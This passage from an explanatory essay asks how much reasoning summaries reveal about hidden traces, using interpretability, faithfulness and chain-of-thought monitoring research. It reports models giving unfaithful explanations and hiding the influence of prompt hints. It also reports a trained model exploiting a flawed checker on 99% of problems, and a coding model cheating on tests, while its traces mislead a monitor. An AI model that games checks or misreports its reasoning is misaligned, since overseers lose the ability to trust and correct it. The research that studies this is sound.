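This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that a network's computation is unknowable, but it is less reassuring about current practice. The researcher in the example knows in advance which two nodes to manipulate, while *The Dead Salmons* concedes that finding the right interventions in a large network is an open problem. The 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had also passed a demanding test of this kind, since each correctly predicted the result of every interchange of activations. *The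 Dead Salmons* recommends that, until better tests are available, researchers report every explanation that passes the existing tests instead of picking one. It applies the same standard to people who believe that each network has one true algorithm, because they too need evidence to identify it.

The reply also helps only people who can intervene, so it doesn't help a customer who has only an answer and a summary from a hosted model.

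### What a model does with 36 + 59

Language models are too large for the exhaustive search that Méloux and colleagues carried out, but researchers can trace some of the pathways in them. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59, and finds two pathways working in parallel. One estimates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

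The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But the trace of its activations showed the same two pathways as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process.

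The researchers have some causal evidence for the last-digit pathway. The same "6 plus 9" feature (a pattern of activation that they could label) was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

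The case has two weaknesses as evidence about reasoning traces. First, the model gave its explanation after the answer, in reply to a question, so it was not a trace that led to the answer. Second, the traced pathways are also an explanation of the kind that Méloux and colleagues found to be non-unique. The Anthropic researchers describe a similar diagram elsewhere in the study as "only a partial account" of what was active in the model.

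In other cases, the model writes out its working before it answers. The same study found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, its activations computed the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and seems to have guessed. A reader of both full texts would have to know that the model had no calculator to suspect that only one of them described the computation.

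Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give more examples in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In one, a model's written steps give the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the mistake, so the 13 must have come from something outside those steps. In tests that put a suggested answer in the prompt, models often adopted the suggestion but seldom said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the paper mentions a criticism that such tests overstate the problem.

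They don't require a trace to record every internal operation. They consider it faithful if it gives the causally important factors and relates them correctly, and they call traces that leave out internal shortcuts "lossy, not false". That seems generous to the explanation of 36 + 59, which reports a carry that the researchers did not find, but it is a fair warning against treating every omission as a deception. Many researchers make the opposite mistake of treating the trace as an account of the computation. With the help of GPT-4o, Barez and colleagues classified 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning as doing this and resting a central claim on it.

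### Several traces behind one answer

Different traces can also lead to the same answer, as the argument from underdetermination requires. Models choose tokens with some randomness, so asking the same question twice normally produces two different traces. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that this variation is valuable, and that always taking the most probable token reduces a model's many possible lines of reasoning to one.

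Even that setting doesn't guarantee the same text every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can depend on which other users' requests the provider is processing. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can make "butter" the more likely word, and everything after it may then differ.

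Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which the text changed considerably from one run to the next while the final answers were much more stable, as one would expect if many traces led to the same answer. However, one of these studies also found that accuracy could vary by double-digit percentages between repeated runs. They also describe self-consistency, a technique that samples several traces for a question and takes the most common answer. It greatly improves results on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and can do so only because separate traces often reach the same correct answer.

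But traces with different wording can use the same method. A hundred traces might all solve the vector problem with ratios, each worded differently. To count methods, a researcher would have to sample many traces, keep those with the same answer and summary, and sort them by method, using a stated rule for when two methods differ.

As with the misreading in run B, the number of strategies matters less than how common each one is. Stable final answers and successful voting support the claim that different traces share answers, but they don't show how common each strategy is or how often a reconstruction would contain the wrong one.

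### From summary to trace, and from trace to computation

A reconstruction made from a summary can explain what the model did internally only if two inferences are correct, one from the summary to the trace and the other from the trace to the computation.

A reconstruction can match a model's hidden trace without matching its computation, as the sum 36 + 59 shows. Suppose that in its trace the model adds 6 and 9, carries the 1 and reaches 95, while its activations use the two pathways that the Anthropic researchers found, one for a rough estimate and one for the last digit. The summary mentions only that the model added the numbers. A reconstruction would probably describe carrying the 1, since people normally explain sums that way, and so would match the trace but not the computation. A reconstruction that described the two pathways would be wrong about the trace but closer to the computation.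 The natural test, comparing reconstructions with real traces, would therefore favor the one that was further from the computation.

A provider that still has the trace is in a much better position than its customers, because it doesn't need a reconstruction and can run the text through the model again to recover the activations, apart from small rounding differences. It would then have to turn those activations into a unique series of steps, which Méloux and colleagues found difficult even with complete information.

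An auditor can find out whether a model wrote down a plan to ignore an instruction by reading the full trace instead of a summary. But the trace alone isn't enough to establish whether a hint in the prompt determined the answer, because the model may never mention the hint there.

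## How to measure the information a summary carries

An auditor who can't get the full trace has to work from the question, the answer and the summary. Information theory can measure how much of the trace these determine. This is easy to calculate for invented examples but hard for real traces. The theory's definitions help in both cases, because people tend to confuse a summary's length with how much a reader can learn from it.

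### Entropy and mutual information

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, one particular outcome out of 16 equally likely ones has 4 bits, and a certainty has none. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity is its average surprise. For a trace T that could take various values t,

H(T) = Σ P(t) log₂(1/P(t)).

The entropy is log₂ n bits when n values are equally likely, and smaller when their probabilities are unequal. If half of all runs on the vector problem misread b, whether a given run did so has an entropy of 1 bit. If only one run in 500 misreads b, the entropy is about 0.02 bits, because guessing that a run read b correctly is nearly always right. Many papers use natural logarithms and give entropies in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

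*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows something else. For a summary S,

H(T | S) = Σ P(s) H(T | S = s).

*Mutual information*, I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S), is the average amount by which knowing the summary S reduces uncertainty about the trace T. The average is never negative, but a particular summary can leave a reader less certain than before. For example, a reader who is almost sure that the model read b correctly might think the odds are even after learning that it "went back over the signs", and their uncertainty would rise from 0.02 bits to 1 bit.

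Write X for the question, T for the trace, Y for the answer and S for the summary. The information that the answer and the summary carry about the trace is then

I(T; Y,S | X) = H(T | X) − H(T | X,Y,S).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of someone who has only the question but knows exactly how often the model writes each possible trace. The second is this person's remaining uncertainty after seeing the answer and the summary, and it measures the underdetermination. If it is zero, the visible output fixes the trace. Everything here is conditional on X because someone who reads a question about parallel vectors already knows, without a summary, that the trace will mention vectors.

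### Sixteen traces for one problem

Suppose the model has four strategies for the vector problem. Three are familiar (ratios, the cross product and comparing coefficients). The fourth uses the fact that two vectors are parallel exactly when the absolute value of their dot product equals the product of their lengths. Squaring both sides and simplifying gives (3k + 1)² = 0, so k = −1/3 again. With each strategy, the model may or may not make and repair an arithmetic slip, and it may or may not begin another attempt and drop it. There are therefore 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of trace. If each kind counts as a single trace and all 16 are equally likely, H(T | X) is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

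All 16 traces end in −1/3, so the answer rules out none of them and carries 0 bits. A summary that names the strategy leaves four traces, which reduces the uncertainty from 4 bits to 2, so the summary carries 2 bits. The best reconstruction from that summary will always have the right strategy, but it will match the whole trace only one time in four.

The answer and the summary can also carry the same information twice:

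I(T; Y,S | X) = I(T; Y | X) + I(T; S | X,Y).

If the answer is a worked solution that always follows the trace's strategy, it already carries the 2 bits, so naming the strategy again in the summary adds no information.

The number of bits also doesn't show what the information is about. A summary that reported whether there was a slip and whether there was a dropped attempt, but not the strategy, would carry 2 bits too. A developer looking for arithmetic errors would much prefer it.

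### A summary that mentions half the slips

Now suppose the summary names the strategy and also mentions half of the slips that occur, but never invents one. Out of 16 runs, one for each trace, eight contain a slip, and four of those have summaries that mention it. The other 12 summaries mention no slip, and eight of them come from runs without one. A summary that mentions no slip therefore raises the probability that there was none only from 1/2 to 2/3.

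Before seeing the summary, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about slips. A mention removes all of it. If the summary is silent, the odds are two to one that the run was clean, which leaves 0.918 bits. Three summaries in four are silent, so the average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and the summary carries about 0.31 bits about slips. This is less than half a bit, even though the summary mentions half the slips, because silence is weak evidence. A reader who takes it to mean that the run was clean will be wrong a third of the time. The summary raises the chance of reconstructing the whole trace correctly from 1/4 to 3/8.

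A summary's mention of a step is informative only to the extent that it depends on what happened in the reasoning. If every summary contained the phrase "double-checking the arithmetic", whether or not the model checked anything, the phrase would carry 0 bits of information about checking.

When errors are rare, the figure in bits can be misleadingly small. Suppose that one run in 500 contains a misreading and the summaries mention half of these. A summary then carries only about 0.009 bits about whether a misreading occurred, because there were only 0.021 bits of uncertainty to begin with. But an investigator who reads one of the mentions has found a misreading. It is better to report the share of the uncertainty removed (about 45% here, and 31% in the example with equal odds), along with the probability of an error when the summary mentions one and when it doesn't.

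### Why length is a poor guide

Zhang and colleagues' median compression of 4.2 to 1 is a ratio of token counts, so it doesn't imply that a summary keeps about a quarter of the information in a trace. Information depends on how hard the tokens were to predict. A trace that writes the same equation three times is longer than one that writes it once, but a reader could have supplied almost everything in the second and third copies.

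The connection between prediction and compression makes this measurement exact. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) traces the connection to Shannon's source coding theorem, by which entropy limits how far a text can be compressed, on average, without losing any words. Arithmetic coding comes close to this limit. It uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token that a model predicted with probability p, so a highly predictable token takes almost no space to store.

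Many tokens in reasoning traces are easy to predict. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, as it worked on mathematics competition problems. They calculated the entropy of each next-token prediction, which was below 0.01 for just over half of the tokens and above 0.672 for a fifth. The predictable tokens were mostly the ends of words and pieces of code or formulas, and the unpredictable ones were words like "wait", "however" and "suppose". In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

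A summary a quarter as long as its trace could keep nearly all of the trace's information or, if it consisted of stock phrases, almost none. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) had models of various sizes summarise documents for a given query, and estimated the mutual information between document and summary. The larger models' summaries carried more information in total and more per token. On one collection of financial documents, the estimate stopped rising once the summarising model had 3 billion parameters. However, the number of documents compared limits how high the estimate can go, so a plateau does not necessarily mean that a better summary could not carry more information.

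### A rough estimate for a real trace

The entropy of a whole trace is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each given the text before it. Multiplying a published average entropy per token by a typical trace length therefore gives a rough estimate of H(T | X).

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, measured the average entropy per token for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model, as it wrote its own traces. It was 0.45 nats (about 0.65 bits) on competition mathematics and 0.56 nats (about 0.81 bits) on school mathematics. At these rates, a trace of 2,500 tokens, about the length implied by Zhang and colleagues' medians, would contain about 1,600 to 2,000 bits.

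A summary can't carry more information about the trace than its own entropy. At the same rates, a 592-token summary would have an entropy of 380 to 480 bits and would leave well over 1,000 bits of the trace undetermined. Summaries probably repeat themselves less than traces do, so this entropy estimate may be too low, and a worked answer would further reduce the number of undetermined bits. But for the summary alone to determine the trace, each of its tokens would have to carry at least 2.7 bits of information about the trace, not counting any entropy from the summarizer's own choice of words.

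The estimate makes several assumptions, none of them safe:

- *The small model's average applies to a large commercial one.* Papamichalis and Ruane tested nothing above 3 billion parameters. The figures from Wang and colleagues provide a floor for a somewhat larger model. If a fifth of the tokens have an entropy above 0.672, the average must be at least 0.13, which would put a trace of 2,500 tokens at nearly 500 bits or more (if their logarithms are natural ones, as is usual).
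- *The length is typical.* The average traces reported in *TRACE* (2026) ranged from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for another open model, QwQ-32B. At 0.65 bits per token, that is anything from 330 to 3,400 bits.
- *The average doesn't change with length.* In fact *PEAR* (2025) found that models with longer responses also had higher entropy per token, so the range is probably wider still.
- *The provider samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities.* Settings that favour the likeliest tokens reduce the entropy.

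A real trace probably contains between a few hundred and a few thousand bits, but a more precise estimate isn't possible. If a summary left only 300 bits undetermined, and the compatible traces were all equally likely, there would be about 10⁹⁰ of them. In practice some will be more likely than others, which can make guessing easier than the entropy suggests. Suppose one trace has probability 1/2 and about a million others split the rest equally. The entropy is about 11 bits, the same as for 2,048 equally likely traces, but someone who always guesses the most likely trace will be right half the time. Nothing suggests that any one long reasoning trace is this much more likely than the alternatives, so an attempt to recover the exact words will almost certainly fail.

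Most of these bits don't concern the reasoning, though. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. Many of the rest reflected different ways of phrasing a thought or setting out a calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model whose probability is split between "company" and "company's", which raises the entropy although the choice doesn't affect the reasoning.

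Papamichalis and Ruane come closest to separating the wording of a trace from its reasoning. They split each prediction into three choices: whether to write a connective or formatting token, which one to write, and what substantive token to write otherwise. The substantive part accounted for 61–62% of the entropy in R1-Distill-1.5B's own traces. The remaining 38–39% isn't only wording, because the same model's choice of connective carried 1.16 bits about the next substantive token, as one would expect if "wait" and "thus" tend to be followed by different content. Other researchers divide wording from reasoning differently, and *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on what token entropy captures.

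### Asking about one feature

Most people who want a reconstruction are interested in a particular feature of the trace and not in its exact words. Let F be one such feature, for instance "the trace contains an arithmetic error". The relevant quantity is then

I(F; Y,S | X) = H(F | X) − H(F | X,Y,S),

which is one part of the total:

I(T; Y,S | X) = I(F; Y,S | X) + I(T; Y,S | X,F).

The fraction of a trace's information that survives in its summary reveals little about whether any one feature survives. The answer to a yes-or-no question about the trace, such as whether there was an error, has at most 1 bit of entropy, whereas the whole trace may have 1,600. A summary could therefore preserve 99.9% of the information in the trace and still not indicate whether there was an error. A one-word note, "error" or "none", could indicate this while leaving out almost everything else.

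The total also includes trivial information. When Papamichalis and Ruane deleted the marked final answer from traces on school mathematics, 84% still contained the correct answer somewhere. Someone who sees that the answer is 12 can therefore predict that "12" appears in the trace. On a question with many possible answers, this could add several bits to the total, but those bits don't help explain how the model reached 12.

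A researcher can estimate the information about a single feature with an open model whose traces are visible. The steps are to:

1. run the model many times on a set of questions and keep the traces;
2. have a summarizer condense each trace;
3. label each trace for the feature, using a rule fixed in advance;
4. train one predictor to guess the label from the question alone, and another to guess it from the question, answer and summary;
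5. test both on new runs, and subtract the second predictor's average surprise at the true labels from the first's.

The result is an estimate in bits. The first predictor is needed because hard questions produce more errors, and a summary shouldn't get credit for information already in the question. The labelling rule determines, for example, whether the ratio and cross-product routes count as one method. The estimate still depends on the predictors, and a better predictor might find evidence in the summaries that a weaker one missed.

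### Information that a reader can use

Suppose the summary of a run on the vector problem includes the line "from 1 = −3t, k = t". A reader who knows the algebra will recognise that the run compared coefficients, since no other route has that equation, but a reader who doesn't will learn nothing about the strategy. The mutual information is the same for both, because Shannon's definitions assume a reader who can work out everything that follows from the text.

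Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the reader. Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader, for example all the classifiers that a certain network could learn. H_V(F | S) is the lowest average surprise about F that any predictor in V can achieve by using S, and H_V(F) is the lowest that any can achieve without it. The usable information is

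I_V(S → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | S).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional form, which counts only what S adds to something the reader already has. The conditional form is the relevant one for reconstruction.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an intercepted, encrypted message. It can carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power would decrypt it, but nobody can use that information without such power. Developers are in the same position when Anthropic's API gives them an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. If the key is 256 bits long, which is common, someone who knows the encryption method is missing at most 256 bits. The encrypted copy of a 1,600-bit trace therefore carries more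 than 1,300 bits of information about the trace, though in practice the developer can't use any of it. A definition that ignored the reader's computing power would imply that this trace is hardly underdetermined.

How unpredictable a text is also depends on the reader. Papamichalis and Ruane had several models predict the same human-written solutions to school mathematics problems, one token at a time. The predictions of GPT-2, an early language model, had an average entropy of 2.89 nats per token, compared with 0.49 for the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B. Part of the gap may arise because the two models divide text into tokens differently, but most of it is presumably because the newer model is much better at mathematics.

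A reconstruction carries no more information about the hidden trace than the visible output did, but it can increase the usable information. The first part follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality, which says that transforming a text can't increase its mutual information with something else. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing data in general creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. For example, a reconstruction might spell out "1 = −3t" as a full comparison of coefficients, which would help the reader who didn't recognise it, but it will spell out its invented steps just as clearly.

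Any measurement of this kind should therefore specify the reader. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) do this in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which tests whether a trace contains enough information to determine the answer. They measure the answer's remaining entropy with an outside model, because using the model that wrote the trace would make the test circular. They then checked several such measures on two models, using cases where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. One model acknowledged the hint in its trace in 89.4% of these cases and the other in 54.3%. The entropy measure ranked the two models correctly, but a measure of how much the prediction changes when the trace is removed showed a significant difference in the wrong direction. A sensibly defined measure can fail to track what it should, so a measure of summaries needs a similar check against traces that researchers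 can read.

### Ideal readers and real ones

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, develop a theory of how well a reader can do. Their readers are monitors, language models that read another model's trace to detect behaviour such as cheating on the tests in a programming task. The prompt leads to a trace, the prompt and trace lead to an output, and the monitor tries to predict some attribute of the output. The *uplift* is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

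0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2I),

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the attribute and the trace, given the prompt.

The proof compares the probabilities that the two monitors assign to the attribute. The gain in accuracy can't exceed the total difference between these probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds that difference in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose average over all traces is the mutual information.

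A trace can therefore help a monitor only if it carries information about the attribute. Since the attribute depends on the output, the trace must also carry some information about the output. But this isn't sufficient, because all of that information may be about something other than the attribute. Similarly, the summary that named only the strategy carried 2 bits about the trace but none about slips.

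Reconstruction infers the trace from the output, which is the reverse of what a monitor does. Anwar and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their analysis covers properties of the computation itself. But the proof of the inequality would work for any feature and any evidence, so the inequality also limits how much more accurately someone can judge a feature of the trace after seeing the answer and the summary.

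In the example where summaries mention half the slips, 0.31 bits is 0.22 nats, so accuracy can rise by at most 66 percentage points, but it rises by only 25, from 1/2 to 3/4. The limit is loose, and above half a nat it excludes nothing. It is most useful for showing that a summary is nearly worthless, since one with 0.01 bits about a feature can't raise accuracy by more than 12 points. A summary can also provide useful evidence without raising accuracy. If it raises the probability of a misreading from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10, the best guess is still that there was none, but an investigator would have good reason to look further.

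Real monitors fall short of the ideal one for two reasons. They may misestimate which outputs tend to follow a given trace, which Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap*. They may also fail to detect the attribute even when they are given the output, which is the *elicitation error*. The expected divergence between the real and the ideal monitor's predictions is at most the sum of these two errors.

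This result carries over to reconstruction, with the trace in place of the output. The information gap is then the difference between the reader's probabilities for the compatible traces and the correct probabilities, and the elicitation error is the reader's failure to spot, say, a repaired slip in a trace that contains one. Neither includes the uncertainty an ideal reader would still have. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the main problem for monitors of current models. For reconstruction the information gap is probably worse, because outsiders have to learn what hidden traces are like from the traces of other models. Anwar and colleagues show that a monitor has no information gap if it uses the monitored model's own probabilities, but an outsider doesn't have those.

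Their experiments show that a real reader can badly misjudge a legible trace. In one, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, using a flawed checker that accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to exploit the flaw on 99% of problems. Its traces looked like genuine attempts and included correct intermediate steps, and a monitor judged only 32% of cases correctly. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model both for satisfying the monitor and for mutual information between trace and output, it exploited the flaw about 1% of the time, and the monitor was right in 94% of cases.

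These accuracy figures should be compared with a baseline. In a programming task, the monitor was right about 92% of the time when the model was rewarded only for passing the visible tests. But about 96% of the model's outputs were cheats, so a monitor that ignored the trace and always answered "cheating" would have been right more often. The estimates of mutual information also need to be interpreted carefully. The method compares each output with 16 traces written for the same prompt, so before the adjustment for output length, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Some of the published averages are below zero, which is impossible for mutual information itself.

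In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces by penalizing length, and had another model rate the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training to increase the mutual information between trace and output recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The scores are a model's ratings rather than measurements of information in bits, and the experiment tested shorter traces rather than summaries. Still, recovering that much of the score with so little added length would be surprising if information were proportional to length.

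## What summaries leave out and get wrong: discarded attempts and errors

A summarizer that condenses a long trace has to drop most of it. Discarded attempts and repaired errors are obvious things to cut because the answer doesn't depend on them, but they are often what a developer looking for a fault most wants to see. Finding out what happens to them requires comparing summaries with the full traces, and outsiders normally have only the summaries.

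### Hidden traces beside their summaries

In August 2026, researchers who had obtained some hidden traces published a small comparison of traces with the summaries users saw. On programming-contest problems, traces from Claude models were about five times as long as their summaries. The researchers looked more closely at 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all for problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. They used language models to flag suspicious summaries, read every trace and its summary themselves, and published three cases in which the summary misrepresented the trace or left out nearly everything.

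One problem concerns a region of the plane x + y + z = 75. Its area has the form a√b, and the question asks for a + b. Claude Opus 4.8 began with the answer, 510, apparently from memory, and then tried to recall the matching area. It wrote 225√3/2 with a question mark, gave up on remembering and calculated it. The region is a triangle with area 507√3, so a + b = 507 + 3 = 510. The summary includes this calculation and the correct area, but earlier it states, with no question mark, that the region "has area 225".

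An area of 225 can't give a + b = 510, so an attentive reader might notice that something was wrong. They still couldn't tell whether the model had guessed the number, miscalculated it or never written it at all. Anyone reconstructing the trace has to account for the number, and might naturally invent a faulty calculation that leads to 225 and a correction that replaces it, neither of which is in the real trace.

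In another problem, about a rectangle inside a circle, Claude Opus 4.8 again gave the answer first. Both the trace and the summary open with 293. The trace continues "Let me verify by computing", and the model then sets up coordinates and finds an area of 288/5, which gives 288 + 5 = 293. The summary replaces that phrase with "Let me set up coordinates", followed by the same calculation. This small omission removes the words that identify the calculation as a check on an answer the model already had, so a reader could easily take the calculation for the source of the answer.

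The case from GPT-5.6 Sol is the most extreme. The letters A to L are paired at random, and each of the six pairs forms a word with its letters in alphabetical order. The question asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. In the trace, the model counted the pairings that work. If G is the first letter of its word, it has five possible partners, with 360 pairings for each. If G is the second letter, its partner must be F, which adds 120. That makes 1,920 pairings out of 10,395, or 128/693, and the answer is 128 + 693 = 821. The model then rechecked the count, including the case of the word FG, and finally considered how to present the solution.

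The summary covers only those last thoughts. It has the heading "Formulating steps", calls a step-by-step approach "a great way to clarify things" and contains no mathematics. It resembles the sample summary about the capital of France in OpenAI's guide, but in that case there was almost no reasoning to report.

The researchers point out that providers typically use a cheaper, less capable model to write summaries, and they think these failures are to be expected when a weaker model condenses a stronger model's work.

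The same comparison also found something more favourable to the summaries. In nine of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, and in eight of those nine cases the summary did too. A summarizer that tidied every trace into a conventional derivation would have moved the answer to the end. The ninth summary, of the rectangle problem, also opens with 293, but the researchers counted it separately because it lost the phrase about verifying. Anthropic's summarizer therefore seems fairly reliable at showing when the model stated an answer before doing the work, even though this is a rather unflattering fact about a trace.

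The comparison is too small to give a rate for anything else. It has one trace per problem, and the researchers chose the three published cases because they were striking. They don't report how many summaries dropped a discarded attempt or a repaired error. Their copies of the traces were also imperfect. They kept only copies within 5% of the length the provider reported, which catches large gaps but not wrong words, and traces that were hard to copy are missing from the sample. The problems had also been public for some time, which may be why the model could recall so many answers. Summaries of its work on unfamiliar problems could look quite different.

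### What the final value reveals

If a summary leaves out an error, a wrong answer still shows that something went wrong somewhere in the reasoning. But reasoning can fail many times and still reach the right answer.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model whose full thinking Anthropic still showed. The model was given puzzles, and a simulator checked every solution it considered in its trace. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and mostly found the right one late. On the hardest puzzles, it never found the right solution. Someone who saw only a correct final answer could not tell whether the model had considered wrong solutions, or whether it had done so before or after finding the right one.

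In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find which errors reach the answer. They divide a trace into steps, mostly single sentences, and label each by its role, such as planning, reasoning, assumption, reflection or conclusion. They also draw labelled links from earlier steps to later ones. An "infer" link runs from a premise to what follows from it, and a "verify" link from a step to a plan to check it. An "attack" link runs from a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it, and a "backtrack" link from a plan to the alternative that replaces it.

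Suppose that on the vector problem the model drops a minus sign, calculates the first component of a − 3b as −8, checks its work and corrects the component to 10. "Infer" links run from the coordinates to both numbers, and an "attack" link runs from −8 to 10. Only the 10 is a premise for k = −1/3. Lee and colleagues would call the −8 an *unused* error.

They call an error *neglected* if it is a premise for a correct answer. Run B, which misread b as (3, 2) and still got −1/3, contains one. If the model had never noticed the wrong −8, it would have ended with k = −7/3, and the error would count as *faithful*, meaning that it carried through to a wrong answer. (This has nothing to do with whether a trace faithfully describes the computation.)

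Four members of the team first labelled 31 traces by hand, two people per trace, and the pairs agreed closely. Google's Gemini models then labelled 1,260 traces from five models, and another Gemini model judged whether each reasoning step was correct. The table gives the results for the three reasoning models on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

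| Model and test | Erroneous steps | Unused | Neglected | Carried through to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 123 | 98 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 215 | 192 | 8 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 61 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 3,398 | 2,813 | 203 | 382 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 2,928 | 2,529 | 156 | 243 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 1,409 | 1,060 | 108 | 241 |

If each row counts equally, 79.6% of the errors were unused, 6.0% were neglected and 14.4% carried through to a wrong answer. For QwQ-32B on AIME, 110 of the 123 errors left no sign in the final answer. Errors by gpt-oss-120b on the same test were visible in the answer more often, since a third of them made it wrong. On the science questions, about a sixth of its errors did. Lee and colleagues attribute such differences to the multiple-choice format, in which a model can write down the wrong molecule and still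 pick the right option.

These figures depend on imperfect automatic labels. When Lee and colleagues reviewed 153 steps that the judge had marked as wrong, 94 were clearly wrong, 29 were somewhat wrong and 30 were not wrong. A correct step that the judge marked as wrong may well support a correct answer, so the count of neglected errors is probably too high. An error can look unused if the labelling model missed the link to a step that used it. Lee and colleagues examined 30 unused errors by hand and attributed only three to a missing link. In 12 cases the reasoning model had switched to another strategy, in ten it had caught and corrected the mistake, in three it had rejected the assumption behind the step, and two were facts that the problem didn't need.

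The team also used GPT-5.1 to relabel DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces. The share of errors that went unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that carried through to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The conclusion that most errors are unused is therefore fairly safe, but the split among the rest is much less reliable.

An unused error can still affect later steps. A failed attempt at the cross product might lead a model to compare coefficients instead, so the method of the final solution would depend on the failure. Lee and colleagues' links show how statements relate in the text, but they correspond poorly to a measure of how strongly one step influences another.

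### What a worked answer reveals

A full worked solution would probably expose the misreading in run B, but a writer has no reason to include errors that the solution doesn't use. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes the usual contrast, in which a trace may start from a wrong assignment to a variable, run into an inconsistency and rederive the result, whereas the final response is a streamlined, unified argument.

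Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, compared the traces and written answers of seven open models on 3,138 mathematics problems. A language model divided each text into steps and classified them with a scheme from education research that separates, for instance, recalling a fact from applying a procedure. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. "Evaluating", the category most relevant to errors, covers checking a result and criticising an approach. It made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces but only 5.4% of the steps in the answers. Recalling and applying together accounted for nearly three quarters of the steps in the answers.

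These are shares of steps, so if the answers were also shorter than the traces, as they usually are, the number of checks fell by even more. But "evaluating" isn't the same as backtracking, because it includes routine checks that confirm a correct result and may miss abandoned attempts that the model never criticised.

Models' answers can also leave out the influence of something misleading in the question. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open models on questions with misleading hints and found that the answer text didn't mention the hint in 55.4% of the cases where the trace acknowledged its influence. The figure was above 90% for gpt-oss-120b and Step-3.5-Flash, though some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers were cut short. An investigator who wanted to know why an answer was wrong would need to know about a misleading hint, just as they would need to know about an arithmetic slip.

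The number of hidden tokens that the provider charges for gives outsiders one more clue. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct, and the strongest sign of a wrong answer was a long trace. Length alone is still weak evidence, because a classifier that used only length would pick out the incorrect trace from a pair of one correct and one incorrect about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result also applies only to wrong answers. When the answer is right, a long trace might contain three abandoned attempts or one very thorough check, and outsiders can't tell which from its length.

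### Whether summaries keep failed attempts

Readers will therefore usually see a repaired error or an abandoned attempt only if the summary mentions it. A complete list would be too long for a short summary, so the summarizer has to choose which to include. QwQ-32B's traces on AIME averaged 456 steps in Lee and colleagues' data. Across reasoning models, traces averaged 19.1 checks on intermediate steps and 6.1 on a final answer.

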